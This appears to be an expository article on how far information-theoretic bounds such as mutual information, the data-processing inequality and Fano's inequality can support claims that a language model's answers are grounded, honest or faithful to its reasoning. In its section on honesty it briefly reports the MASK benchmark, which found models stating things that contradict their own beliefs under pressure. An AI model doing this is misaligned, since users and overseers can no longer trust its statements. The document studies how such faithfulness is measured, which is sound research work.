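# How far information-theoretic guarantees can support claims that a model is faithful

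## Entropy, mutual information and the two inequalities behind most guarantees

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty and how much one quantity reveals about another. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 to study the storage and transmission of data. Statisticians later used it to prove that no method can learn certain things from a given amount of data, and researchers now apply it to neural networks. Much of that work concerns faithfulness, which is the match between what a model's output appears to rest on (a document, a stated reason, a belief) and what produced it.

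The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can directly observe how a language model reaches a decision. Researchers therefore judge faithfulness by proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Information-theoretic theorems are attractive because they seem to avoid this problem. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, value information theory for its "algorithm-independent" limits, which hold for every possible way of turning data into a guess. Such limits can be applied without examining the network's internals. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) emphasizes that its bound on what a model can recover from a prose description of a data record contains no parameter count, training-set size or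 inference-time compute. Some information measures also need only a model's output probabilities. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) recommends two of these for models whose weights are unavailable, although it found one of them unreliable on its own and relied mainly on measures that use gradients.

### Measuring uncertainty

Take a question with four possible answers, A to D, each equally likely to be right. The entropy of the right answer X is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of whichever answer turns out to be right:

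H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

If X has four equally likely values, its entropy H(X) is 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions needed to identify the value ("Is it A or B?", then "Is it the first of the pair?"). Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) show in *Information Theory* that the smallest average number of such questions always lies between H(X) and H(X) + 1. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 gives entropy in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

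Now suppose a system answers questions of this kind. It is right 70% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, so each of the three wrong answers comes up 10% of the time. Call its output Y. Someone who sees the output "B" should put 70% on B and 10% on each of the others. The uncertainty that remains, averaged over the possible outputs, is the conditional entropy:

H(X | Y) = Σ p(y) H(X | Y = y)

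Here it is 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂(10), or about 1.36 bits. Mutual information is the drop from the first figure to the second:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits

So a system that is right 70% of the time removes only about a third of the uncertainty.

Mutual information is the average drop in entropy, and a single observation can raise entropy instead. Polyanskiy and Wu give an example in which X is 1 if at least one of two fair coins lands heads, and 0 otherwise. Before any observation, X has 0.81 bits of entropy. If the first coin lands tails, X depends only on the second coin, and the entropy of X rises to 1 bit. A guarantee in terms of mutual information therefore applies to the average over a population of questions, and any one answer may be much worse than that average.

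A second route to the same number goes through the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence D(P ‖ Q) is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. The divergence of an always-heads coin from a fair coin is 1 bit, but the divergence of a fair coin from an always-heads coin is infinite, because a single tail rules out the always-heads coin. Mutual information is the divergence of the joint distribution of X and Y from the distribution they would have if independent, D(P(X,Y) ‖ P(X)P(Y)). In the example, this means comparing the beliefs 70/10/10/10 with the starting beliefs 25/25/25/25, which again gives 0.64 bits.

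*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) lists two properties of mutual information: it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and one-to-one relabelling leaves it unchanged. The second property means that a system's output can be fully informative about the right answer without ever being right. For example, a system that always outputs the letter after the right one (B for A, and A for D) is never right, yet its output carries the full 2 bits. Conversely, if A is the right answer 70% of the time, a system that always prints A is right 70% of the time, but its output carries no information about the right answer.

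Conditional mutual information is what Y reveals about X to someone who already has a third variable, Z:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the natural measure of what a document adds once the reader has the question. It can be smaller or larger than I(X; Y). If Z is a copy of Y, then Y adds nothing and I(X; Y | Z) is zero. It is larger if, for example, X and Z are independent fair coin flips and Y records whether they match. Y alone gives no information about X, but Y and Z together determine X, so I(X; Y) is 0 and I(X; Y | Z) is 1 bit.

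### The data-processing inequality

Suppose a model never sees a document, only a summary of it. Whatever it does with the summary, it cannot extract more about the document than the summary contains. The data-processing inequality makes this exact. Its premise is that X, Y and Z form a Markov chain, X → Y → Z, which means that Z depends on X only through Y. Then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The proof uses the chain rule, by which the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X equals what one of them carries plus what the other adds. The split works in either order:

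I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The Markov premise makes I(X; Z | Y) zero, so I(X; Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z). The last term cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). That term is exactly the information about X lost in processing Y into Z. When it is zero, Z keeps all the information Y has about X, and statisticians call Z a sufficient statistic.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the inequality to reasoning in several rounds, where a model receives the evidence only at the start and each later round works only on the previous round's output. Information about the evidence therefore cannot increase from one round to the next. The paper also claims that information is always lost when a round maps different earlier outputs to the same later one, which is too strong. For example, a round that only deletes a random pleasantry from the previous output maps many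 outputs to one but loses no information about the evidence.

The plain inequality gives no rate of loss either. Stronger versions do, for steps with a known amount of noise. Polyanskiy and Wu show that a channel which flips a bit with probability δ passes on at most (1 − 2δ)² of the information that reaches it. If each step flips a bit with probability 10%, at most 64% of the information survives one step and at most 11% survives five. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) applies a bound of this type repeatedly along a chain. Using it requires establishing the noise level of each step in the actual network, which is much harder than writing down the chain.

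Most problems in applying the data-processing inequality come from its premise that the variables form a Markov chain. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate* claims that the chain from record to description to output is Markov "whatever the model", since the model sees the record only through the description. That condition fails if a user pastes the record itself into the prompt. The paper replies that the model learned its methods of analysis from prose, and that these suit tables badly. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim about learning, and the data-processing inequality doesn't support it once the record is in the prompt. *The Reasoning Trap* states explicitly that letting the model consult the evidence again at each step breaks the chain. The chain would also break if the model had learned the right answer during training.

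Failures can be less obvious. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), on generating text without leaking private data, examines a scheme in which each output token depends on a vector of scores and on a set of candidate tokens that other variables determine. Because the output is not a function of the scores alone, the inequality does not apply to the chain that runs through the scores. Conditioning on the other variables does not fix this, because conditional mutual information can exceed unconditional mutual information, as in the matching coins example.

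Adding a variable to the middle of the chain restores the inequality, but with a larger right-hand side. If Z depends on X through both Y and another variable W, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y, W), a variant that Scarlett and Cevher include in their statement of the lemma. If W stands for everything a model absorbed in training, it may be impossible to show that I(X; Y, W) is below 2 bits, and a limit of 2 bits excludes nothing when the question has only 2 bits of uncertainty.

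*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the chain rule to calculate how such a ceiling changes with context. It divides the information that the input carries about the correct output by the entropy of that output. Extra context never lowers this ratio, and raises it by the information the context adds about the output, divided by the same entropy. If some of the missing context cannot be supplied, the ratio stays below 100%. In the running example, a prompt that provides 0.5 of the 2 bits gives a ratio of 25%. This is the share of uncertainty removed, and on its own it is a poor guide to how often the model will be right.

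### From missing information to errors

Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived at MIT in the early 1950s, makes that connection. Let M be the number of possible answers, ε the probability that a guess Y is wrong, and h(ε) the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. Then:

H(X | Y) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1)

Scarlett and Cevher explain Fano's inequality as two questions. Someone who has seen the guess and wants the truth can first ask whether the guess is right, which settles at most h(ε) bits. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction ε of the time, they still have to find the truth among the other M − 1 answers, and that takes at most log₂(M − 1) more bits. For the system that is right 70% of the time, the two terms, h(ε) and ε log₂(M − 1), are 0.88 and 0.48 bits. Their sum, 1.36 bits, equals the conditional entropy from before because the system's errors fall evenly on the wrong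 answers. Xie shows in lecture notes for a course at Duke University that the two sides of the inequality are equal in that case.

Fano's inequality can also turn a limit on information into a limit on accuracy. Suppose there are four equally likely answers, and the model has only a summary that carries 0.5 bits about which one is right. By the data-processing inequality, the model's answer also carries at most 0.5 bits, so at least 1.5 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty remain. Fano's inequality then requires the error rate ε to satisfy h(ε) + 1.585 ε ≥ 1.5. The smallest such ε is about 35.5%, so no model of any size can exceed about 64.5% accuracy from that summary.

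Many proofs use a simpler form that needs no numerical solving. For equally likely answers, with information in bits, it is

ε ≥ 1 − (I(X; Y) + 1) / log₂ M

The convenience has a price when there are few answers, as these figures for the four-answer question show.

| Information about the answer | Highest accuracy, full inequality | Highest accuracy, simple form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 25% | 50% |
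| 0.5 bits | 64.5% | 75% |
| 0.64 bits | 70% | 82% |
| 1 bit | 81% | no limit |
| 1.5 bits | 93% | no limit |

At 1 bit or more, the simple form of the inequality permits every accuracy. With only two possible answers it never rules out any accuracy, and Scarlett and Cevher advise using the full inequality in that case. With thousands of answers, the choice between the two forms hardly matters.

Even the full inequality gives only an upper limit on accuracy, not a prediction of it. TU Berlin's *Fundamental Inequalities*, a set of course notes, warns that the limit can be loose whenever there are more than two answers, and the derivation in Attention Deficits shows two reasons why. First, the inequality allows for h(ε) bits of uncertainty about whether the guess is right, but the actual uncertainty can be smaller. A summary that states the answer outright a quarter of the time and is otherwise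 blank also carries 0.5 bits, but it supports at most 44% accuracy, well under the 64.5% cap, because the reader can see which guesses are safe. Second, the inequality allows for every other answer to remain possible when the guess is wrong. A summary that reliably separates "A or B" from "C or D" carries 1 bit and supports 50% accuracy, against a cap of 81%, because a wrong guess leaves only one candidate and the inequality allows for three.

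*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) extends the argument to language models that answer questions by combining several facts. It conditions every term on the question and the supplied context, and the same two-step split still holds.

### Upper and lower bounds

All of these figures come from a toy example whose probabilities are known. Nobody can list the probabilities for real text, and *CASE* (2026), which trains models to answer in line with their written reasoning, describes its mutual-information terms as intractable. Researchers work with bounds instead. The true value cannot exceed an upper bound or fall below a lower bound.

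Polyanskiy and Wu show how to bound mutual information from below and above by replacing a distribution that is too hard to compute with a guess. The lower bound uses any rule q(x | y) for predicting the right answer from the output. The average of log₂(q(x | y)/p(x)) over real cases never exceeds I(X; Y). If an analyst wrongly believes that the system in the example is right 90% of the time, the formula gives 0.42 bits, against a true value of 0.64. The shortfall is the KL divergence of the true probabilities from the analyst's. The upper bound uses any stand-in for the overall distribution of outputs. It is the KL divergence of each right answer's output distribution from that stand-in, averaged over the right answers. A stand-in of 40/20/20/20, where the truth is 25% each, gives 0.72 bits.

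The claim determines which bound on mutual information a guarantee needs. Showing that an answer carries information from its source requires a lower bound, because an upper bound of 0.72 bits is compatible with an answer that carries none. An upper bound is needed to show that a system cannot do something. With the upper bound of 0.72 bits, Fano's inequality caps accuracy at 72.5%, which is slightly loose but valid. Using the lower bound of 0.42 bits by mistake would give a cap of 61%, which is wrong because the system's accuracy is 70%.

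Privacy claims are of the second kind. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers a sequence of models, each of which holds a secret and passes its output to the next. It uses a conditional data-processing inequality to put an upper bound on how much the final output reveals about all the secrets together. The bound is the sum of what each model's output reveals about its own secret, given the earlier models' secrets.

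CASE needs both lower and upper bounds. To make the answer depend on the written reasoning, its training raises lower bounds on the mutual information between the two, both unconditionally and given the instruction. To remove any separate influence of the instruction on the answer once the reasoning is fixed, it reduces an upper bound on that remaining dependence. Reducing a lower bound would not be enough, because the true dependence could stay as high as before.

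## What claims about grounding, honesty and hallucination assert, and when a bound says something

The claim determines which bound a guarantee needs, so anyone applying a theorem has to start by writing the claim as a statement about particular variables. Seven of them cover almost everything in this literature:

- T, the true answer to the question (X in the earlier example)
- C, the context supplied with the question, such as a retrieved document
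- D, the answer that the context supports, which may differ from the true one
- W, what the model's weights hold about the question after training
- B, the model's internal state, and in particular what it represents as true
- R, the reasoning the model writes
- A, the answer it gives

The weights are fixed after training, but they contain different information about different questions, so W varies across a set of questions, as the other variables do.

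| Claim | What it asserts | What has to be large or small |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is grounded | C supports A, and A depends on C | I(C; A) large |
| The model must state falsehoods at some rate | A differs from T at least that often | I(T; A) small |
| The model must depart from its documents at some rate | A differs from D at least that often | I(D; A) small |
| The model is honest | A asserts what B represents as true | I(B; A) large |
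| The written reasoning is faithful | R settles A, and A depends on R | Uncertainty about A given R small; information about A that C adds to R small |

Grounding requires a document both to support a statement and to influence it, and mutual information bears only on the second. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, study retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a model answers with them in its prompt. They call a citation faithful only if the model received the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected it. Support depends on what the two texts mean, which mutual information doesn't measure.

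The two rows on hallucination need separate theorems, because a proof that a model must get T wrong 10% of the time gives no minimum rate for contradicting documents. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the world but contradicts the passage. The paper proposes that every evaluation specify a reference world, the part of it the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. In the notation above, that amounts to choosing between T and D.

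Honesty concerns whether a model's answer A matches its belief B, and doesn't involve T. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) establish what a model believes by asking it neutral questions, then put it under pressure to say otherwise. They count a statement as a lie when it differs from the belief, and a belief as inaccurate when it differs from the truth. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so evidence that answers track the truth is poor evidence that they track beliefs. I(B; A) is also an imperfect measure of honesty, since a model that always asserted the reverse of its belief would maximise it.

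For written reasoning, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* combines the two conditions in the table with a third, that changing the reasoning changes the answer. The third condition matters because it excludes a model that gives the same answer to everything. Such a model meets the first two conditions perfectly whatever its reasoning contains, since there is no uncertainty about A and nothing for the prompt to add.

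### The model that memorised the document

Suppose two models answer a set of questions with four possible answers, each correct equally often, and each question comes with a document that states the correct one. Both models answer every question correctly, but one reads the documents, while the other remembers them from training and ignores the copies in its prompt. Because both models' answers always match the documents, the mutual information I(C; A) is the full 2 bits for each.

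*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) describes how a common cause can make two variables informative about each other when neither affects the other. Here the common cause is the original text, which reached the prompt and the weights by separate routes. Correcting for this by conditioning on what the weights hold also fails, because the document is then only a copy of something already known. As Janzing and colleagues point out, the conditioned measure is zero for a copy, however strongly the copy drives the outcome, so even the model that reads the document gets 0 bits.

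| | I(C; A) | I(C; A) given W | I(C; A) after swapping in a random answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Model that recites | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Partial information decomposition, which *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) applies to language models, can't distinguish the reader from the reciter using observational data alone either. It splits the information two sources give about a target into a part unique to each, a redundant part found in both, and a synergistic part that requires both together. For both models, all 2 bits are redundant. The models differ only in the last column, and filling it in requires an intervention, which means changing the documents and running the models again.

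In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran that intervention. They chose answers containing a value, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They then replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had used its memory. They discarded the 19% to 24% of cases that gave neither value. Across six models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the remaining claims came from memory. The rate mostly rose with size within one model family, and the largest model tested is small by current standards. Wallat and colleagues used a different test and counted citations instead of claims. They found that models had attached up to 57% of citations to answers they already had.

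These rates depend on the edit. For one 7-billion-parameter model, Abbas and colleagues got 4.6% when they moved the date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. A model may well process the passage but answer differently because the edited date is absurd, and the test counts that answer as memory. The test therefore measures which source determines the answer when the passage and the model's memory conflict, though in ordinary use they mostly agree.

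Models also do not always use the facts they have memorized. The same model could produce the original value without any documents for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of those. Testing what a model has memorized therefore does not show where a given answer came from.

When the passages are unedited, checking whether the cited passage supports the claim cannot show whether a model read the answer there or recalled it from memory, because either way it can give the same answer with the same correct citation. Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checkers were no better than chance at spotting answers from memory, which they attributed to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That explanation fits their experiment badly, because their edit had removed the remembered value from every passage. The cited text therefore contradicted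 the claim, and the checkers did not detect the contradiction, so the experiment also shows that the checkers were weak.

### When the weights also hold the fact

Memory also violates the Markov assumption T → C → A that the data-processing inequality needs, because information about the truth can reach the answer through the weights without passing through C.

Suppose the document, like the mostly blank summary considered earlier, states the answer to only a quarter of the four-way questions. If the chain held, the document's 0.5 bits would cap accuracy at about 64.5%. Suppose also that the weights hold the answer to 60% of the questions, independently of whether the document states it. The model then has the answer from at least one source 70% of the time and guesses right on a quarter of the rest, for an accuracy of 77.5%. If its errors fall evenly on the wrong answers, its output carries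 0.87 bits about the truth, more than the context's 0.5.

The repaired chain is T → (C, W) → A, and it gives

I(T; A) ≤ I(T; C, W) = I(T; C) + I(T; W | C)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 bits, and Fano's inequality then caps accuracy at about 91%, which is true but much less striking. If the system can run searches or call tools, C must also include whatever they return, or the chain fails again.

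*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* shows how easy it is to miss the second route. Its reliability ceiling is the share of uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves. The ceiling rests on a chain in which the model sees the prompt but never the "latent context", which for factual questions includes missing world knowledge. If the facts count as fixed, the words "What is the capital of Germany?" already determine the answer, so the ceiling is 100% and the inequality is valid but excludes nothing. If the facts count as uncertain, the ceiling drops below 100%, but the inequality's premise is false, because the weights come from training on text about those facts and so carry information about the answer that the prompt lacks. The ceiling still holds where training could not have supplied what is missing, such as a user's unstated preferences.

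Treating facts as uncertain is legitimate as long as the weights appear in the chain. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* for a model with no context. They draw the set of true claims at random, train the model on it, and note that its confidence scores carry no more information about which claims are true than its weights do. The weights carry no more information than their own entropy, which is at most 128 billion bits for a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each. This limit rules out nothing for a single question, and starts to rule something out only when the facts together require more bits than the weights can hold.

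The main concern for a guarantee about documents is the term I(T; W | C), which hardly anyone can measure for facts that were public before training ended. It is easier to make this term zero by testing on facts that did not exist when training ended.

### Averages and single answers

Every quantity so far is an average over a set of questions, but someone relying on an answer cares about that particular answer. Statisticians have studied this gap for prediction intervals. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for each patient's fall in blood pressure. If the ranges are guaranteed to be right 95% of the time on average, they can still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for everyone else. Without assumptions about the data, no method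 can give a guarantee for each individual patient unless its ranges are infinitely wide on average.

Requiring the guarantee only within large groups helps less than one might hope. A method can ensure 95% accuracy within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients by being right 99.5% of the time overall, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method free of assumptions does essentially better than this crude approach.

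The same arithmetic applies to bits. Suppose the answers in a test carry 1.9 of a possible 2 bits about their documents, averaged over groups of questions. The 0.1-bit shortfall could come entirely from one group, and if that group is 5% of the questions, its answers may carry no information about their documents. Guaranteeing at least 1 bit in every group that makes up at least 1% of the questions requires an average of 1.99 bits.

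Language models have the same trouble with hard questions. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) studies methods that return a set of sampled answers and guarantee that at least one is correct with a chosen probability. The usual version applies one cutoff to every prompt, and it falls short of the target on hard prompts while exceeding it on easy ones. The paper's method lets the cutoff depend on features of the prompt, which extends the guarantee to groups those features describe. The guarantee still requires new prompts to resemble the ones used for calibration, and it still applies only to groups, not to individual prompts.

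Information can also be measured for a single case, as the log of the factor by which the context raises the probability of one particular answer. *InfoMem* (2026) trains agents that read long texts in pieces and keep a running memory. It rewards a memory that makes the correct answer more probable on the example at hand, because the average is too hard to estimate. This works in training, where the correct answer is known. But the data-processing inequality, under which processing can't increase information, holds only for the average. A misleading document lowers the probability of the true answer, so its single-case value is negative, and discarding the document raises that value to zero.

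Claims for guarantees sometimes treat a score for a whole test set as if it described a single answer. Parcalabescu's *Bounding Hallucinations* presents a grounding score calculated from two error rates on a test set, one of them measured after removing the evidence. Two answers from the same test set get the same score even if one came from the document and the other from memory, so the post is wrong to say that such a number "applies to a single answer after the fact".

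### How much an answer carries, and what it says

Suppose half of a company's contracts are in German and half in English, and a model answers "yes" to every question, in the language of the contract. Its output carries one bit of information about the context, and the dependence is causal because translating the contract into the other language changes the output, but the answer is "yes" regardless of what the contract says.

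Parcalabescu gives a more realistic case. A contract allows a buyer ten working days to report a defect, and the buyer reports one by signed letter after 15. The retriever misses the clause with the deadline and returns only the rule that notices must be in writing. The model finds that the letter complies with that rule and answers that the notice is in time. If the retrieved clause had required notice by telephone, the model would presumably have answered differently, so it has used its context, but the context doesn't support its conclusion.

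Part of the remedy is to measure I(D; A), which ignores the contract's language because D is only the answer that the contract supports. But I(D; A) still reaches its maximum for a model that reverses every "yes" and "no" in its documents, so a figure in bits should be reported with the rate at which A agrees with D. Agreement with D also doesn't show that the document is true.

### Five tests for a guarantee

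A guarantee has to pass five tests before it supports the claim attached to it.

1. The quantity is finite and varies with the model. If it is infinite, or the same for every model, it cannot separate good ones from bad ones.
2. Someone can bound it in the direction the claim needs, from below or from above.
3. Some plausible bad model would fail it. If none would, the bound is vacuous.
4. Someone has checked its assumptions, and above all the Markov chain.
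5. It concerns the property named. A bound on T is no guarantee about B or D.

Some papers state when their own bounds fail the third test. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) uses Fano's inequality to show that a single best guess must often miss when people respond differently to the same situation, and notes that the bound is vacuous when responses vary too little. With four possible responses, the bound rules out no error rate until the entropy of the responses exceeds half its maximum. At 90% of the maximum, the guess must miss at least about half the time.

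*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* also gives a minimum failure rate for long outputs, and calls it trivial for near-deterministic tasks. An output of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 1,660 bits. If the right output has 300 bits of entropy and only an exact match counts, the minimum failure rate is 18% minus the share of uncertainty that the prompt resolves. A prompt that resolves a fifth of the uncertainty therefore makes the bound vacuous.

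All five tests can be applied to a hypothetical company that sells an assistant for yes-or-no questions about supplier contracts. The company runs 1,000 questions, half of which should be answered "yes" according to the contract, and the assistant agrees with the contract on 950. For two equally likely answers, Fano's inequality gives I(D; A) ≥ 1 − h(ε), which is 0.71 bits at an error rate of 5%. The company advertises "0.71 certified bits of grounding".

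The quantity passes the first test, since it runs from 0 to 1 bit and a model that always answers "yes" scores 0. It nearly passes the second. It gives the lower bound that a grounding claim needs, but the results from 1,000 questions are consistent with a true error rate of about 6.5%, so the company should advertise 0.65 bits. The guarantee fails the third test. If the contracts were public before training, a model that recites them from memory with 95% accuracy gets the same score, and that is the model a buyer wants to exclude. The guarantee fails the fourth test because the company assumed, without checking, that the weights hold nothing about these contracts. It fails the fifth because agreement with a document is only half of grounding.

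Randomizing the deciding clause fixes most of these problems. For each contract, the testers toss a coin and rewrite the clause to support "yes" on heads and "no" on tails. They toss the coin after training, and it affects only the contract, so the chain from coin to contract to answer is Markov by construction, whatever the weights contain. If 900 of the 1,000 answers match the coin, the lower bound is 0.53 bits, or 0.47 after allowing for sampling error. A model that recites answers from memory matches the coin only half the time, which gives a bound of 0 bits, so it now fails the test.

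The testers do have to rewrite every trace of the old clause. In an early version of their experiment, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not the titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory. Here, a leftover trace would make the answers match the coin less often, so the assistant would look less grounded than it is.

The company can now claim that, on average, the assistant's answers depend on the clause and agree with it. It still can't tell a customer whether a particular answer is one of the 100 in 1,000 that disagreed with the clause.

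## Why mutual information is often infinite or constant in a trained network

A well-known theory of deep learning relied on the mutual information between a network's input and one of its layers. This quantity fails the first of the five tests. For most of the networks in the dispute over the theory, it is infinite or stays constant whatever the network learns, yet both sides published curves that showed it changing during training.

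### The bottleneck and the information plane

Let X be a network's input, Y the correct label, and L the activations of one layer, meaning the numbers that its neurons pass on. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to summarise X while keeping what matters for Y. The best summary L minimises

I(X; L) − β I(L; Y)

where β sets the value of a bit about the label relative to the cost of a bit about the input. Suppose there are eight equally likely photographs, four of cats and four of dogs. A summary that keeps the whole photograph holds 3 bits about the input and 1 bit about the label. A summary that keeps only the word "cat" or "dog" holds 1 bit about each, so it has dropped 2 bits that the label doesn't need.

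In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that deep networks do something similar layer by layer. The label, the input and the successive layers form a Markov chain, Y → X → L₁ → L₂ and so on, so by the data-processing inequality, information about the input and the label cannot increase with depth. They suggested plotting each layer as a point on the information plane, with I(X; L) on the horizontal axis and I(L; Y) on the vertical one.

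In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked these points through training. Their network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons and learned a yes-or-no rule about 12 binary inputs, which allow 4,096 patterns. The neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. To calculate the information, they sorted each neuron's activation into 30 equal bins. Both coordinates rose early in training, which they called fitting. For most of the remaining time, I(X; L) fell while the network kept its information about the label, which they called compression.

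They believed that compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting", meaning that it largely explained why networks generalise to inputs they were not trained on. They attributed compression to stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. Once the errors are small, these adjustments are mostly noise, so the weights drift at random. On their account, this drift erases details of the input that aren't needed to predict the label.

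### Why the true value cannot rise or fall

Ordinary networks are deterministic once trained, so the same input always gives the same activations. If the inputs also vary continuously and the activation function is strictly increasing, as tanh is, the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite.

1. Take one neuron in the layer. Its activation varies continuously, so no single value has a positive probability, except for special weights such as all zeros.
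2. It is therefore possible to cut the neuron's range into m equally likely intervals. Let J be the number of the interval that the activation falls in.
3. J depends on X only through L, so the data-processing inequality gives I(X; L) ≥ I(X; J).
4. The input fixes the activation, and so also the interval. That makes H(J | X) zero, and I(X; J) = H(J) = log₂ m.
5. Nothing limits m. A thousand intervals show that the layer carries at least 10 bits, a million show at least 20, and so on without end.

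Goldfeld and Polyanskiy restate a theorem by Rana Ali Amjad and Bernhard Geiger that establishes the result for every layer and almost all weights.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby avoided the infinity by treating the 4,096 patterns as the only possible inputs. With n equally likely inputs, I(X; L) cannot exceed log₂ n, which is 12 bits here. However, it almost never falls below that either. Two different inputs x and x′ give a first-layer neuron the same weighted sum only if its weights w satisfy w · (x − x′) = 0 exactly. Randomly drawn weights satisfy such an equation with probability zero. The 4,096 patterns form about 8.4 million pairs, and a finite number of zero probabilities still adds up to zero, so no two inputs collide. A strictly increasing activation function keeps different sums different, and the same argument then applies to the next layer. The activations therefore identify the input,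 H(X | L) is zero, and

I(X; L) = H(X) = log₂ n

By the same reasoning, I(L; Y) equals I(X; Y), which was about 0.99 bits in their task. Every layer is therefore at the same point of the information plane before, during and after training. This holds even for a layer of two neurons, because a real number can have unlimited digits.

### How bins produce a curve

The published curves moved because sorting activations into bins merges values that are distinct in the network. For example, a tanh neuron with a single weight w computes L = tanh(wX), where the input X is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The eight activations are all different whenever w is nonzero, so the true mutual information between X and L is 3 bits. Suppose w grows during training from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 2.

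| Bin width | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1.81 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 3 bits | 2.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 1.81 bits |
| 0.00001 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

At w = 0.5, the positive inputs give activations of 0.46, 0.76, 0.91 and 0.96. Bins of width 0.5 separate the first from the other three, and the negative inputs mirror this, so the entropy is 1.81 bits. At w = 2, all four positive inputs give activations above 0.96 and share a bin, so only the sign of the input can be recovered from the bin.

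With the widest bins, this neuron appears to fit and then compress. With bins of width 0.1 it only compresses, and with the narrowest it does neither. The original network's curves also changed with bin size when Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) recalculated them in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. With bins of width 0.0001, the curves were flat at about 12 bits for nearly all of training.

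Binned values can even violate the data-processing inequality. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, repeated the calculation with 30 bins on a network with a different activation function, and found that information about the label increased from one layer to a later one. True mutual information with the label cannot increase along a Markov chain, so the binned values were not the true mutual information.

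### Tanh against ReLU

The first major challenge to the theory came from experiments. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Dapello, Kolchinsky and colleagues (2018) reran the original code and reproduced both phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Using 100 bins that spanned the largest activations seen in training, they found that the measured information about the input only rose in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU with a different estimator in larger networks that classified handwritten digits.

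In the eight-input neuron, ReLU turns the four negative inputs into zero, so the true information is 2 bits for any positive weight. With bins of width 0.5, the measured value is 0 bits at w = 0.1 and 2 bits at both larger weights. As the weight grows, tanh activations crowd together at the ends of their range, but positive ReLU activations move further apart, so they never fall back into the same bin.

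Saxe and colleagues also tested the two explanations that went with the curves. They trained the tanh network by computing each update from all the examples, which removes the randomness of the batches, and it compressed just as much. To test the link with generalisation, they trained the same network on only 30% of the data, and it overfitted badly but still compressed. Networks without activation functions, for which they could calculate the information exactly after adding a little noise, did not compress, whether they generalised well or badly.

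One of their experiments partly supports the intuition behind the theory. When only some of the inputs mattered for the task, the hidden layer lost information about the irrelevant ones during training, even though its total information about the input rose. But this happened while the network was fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards.

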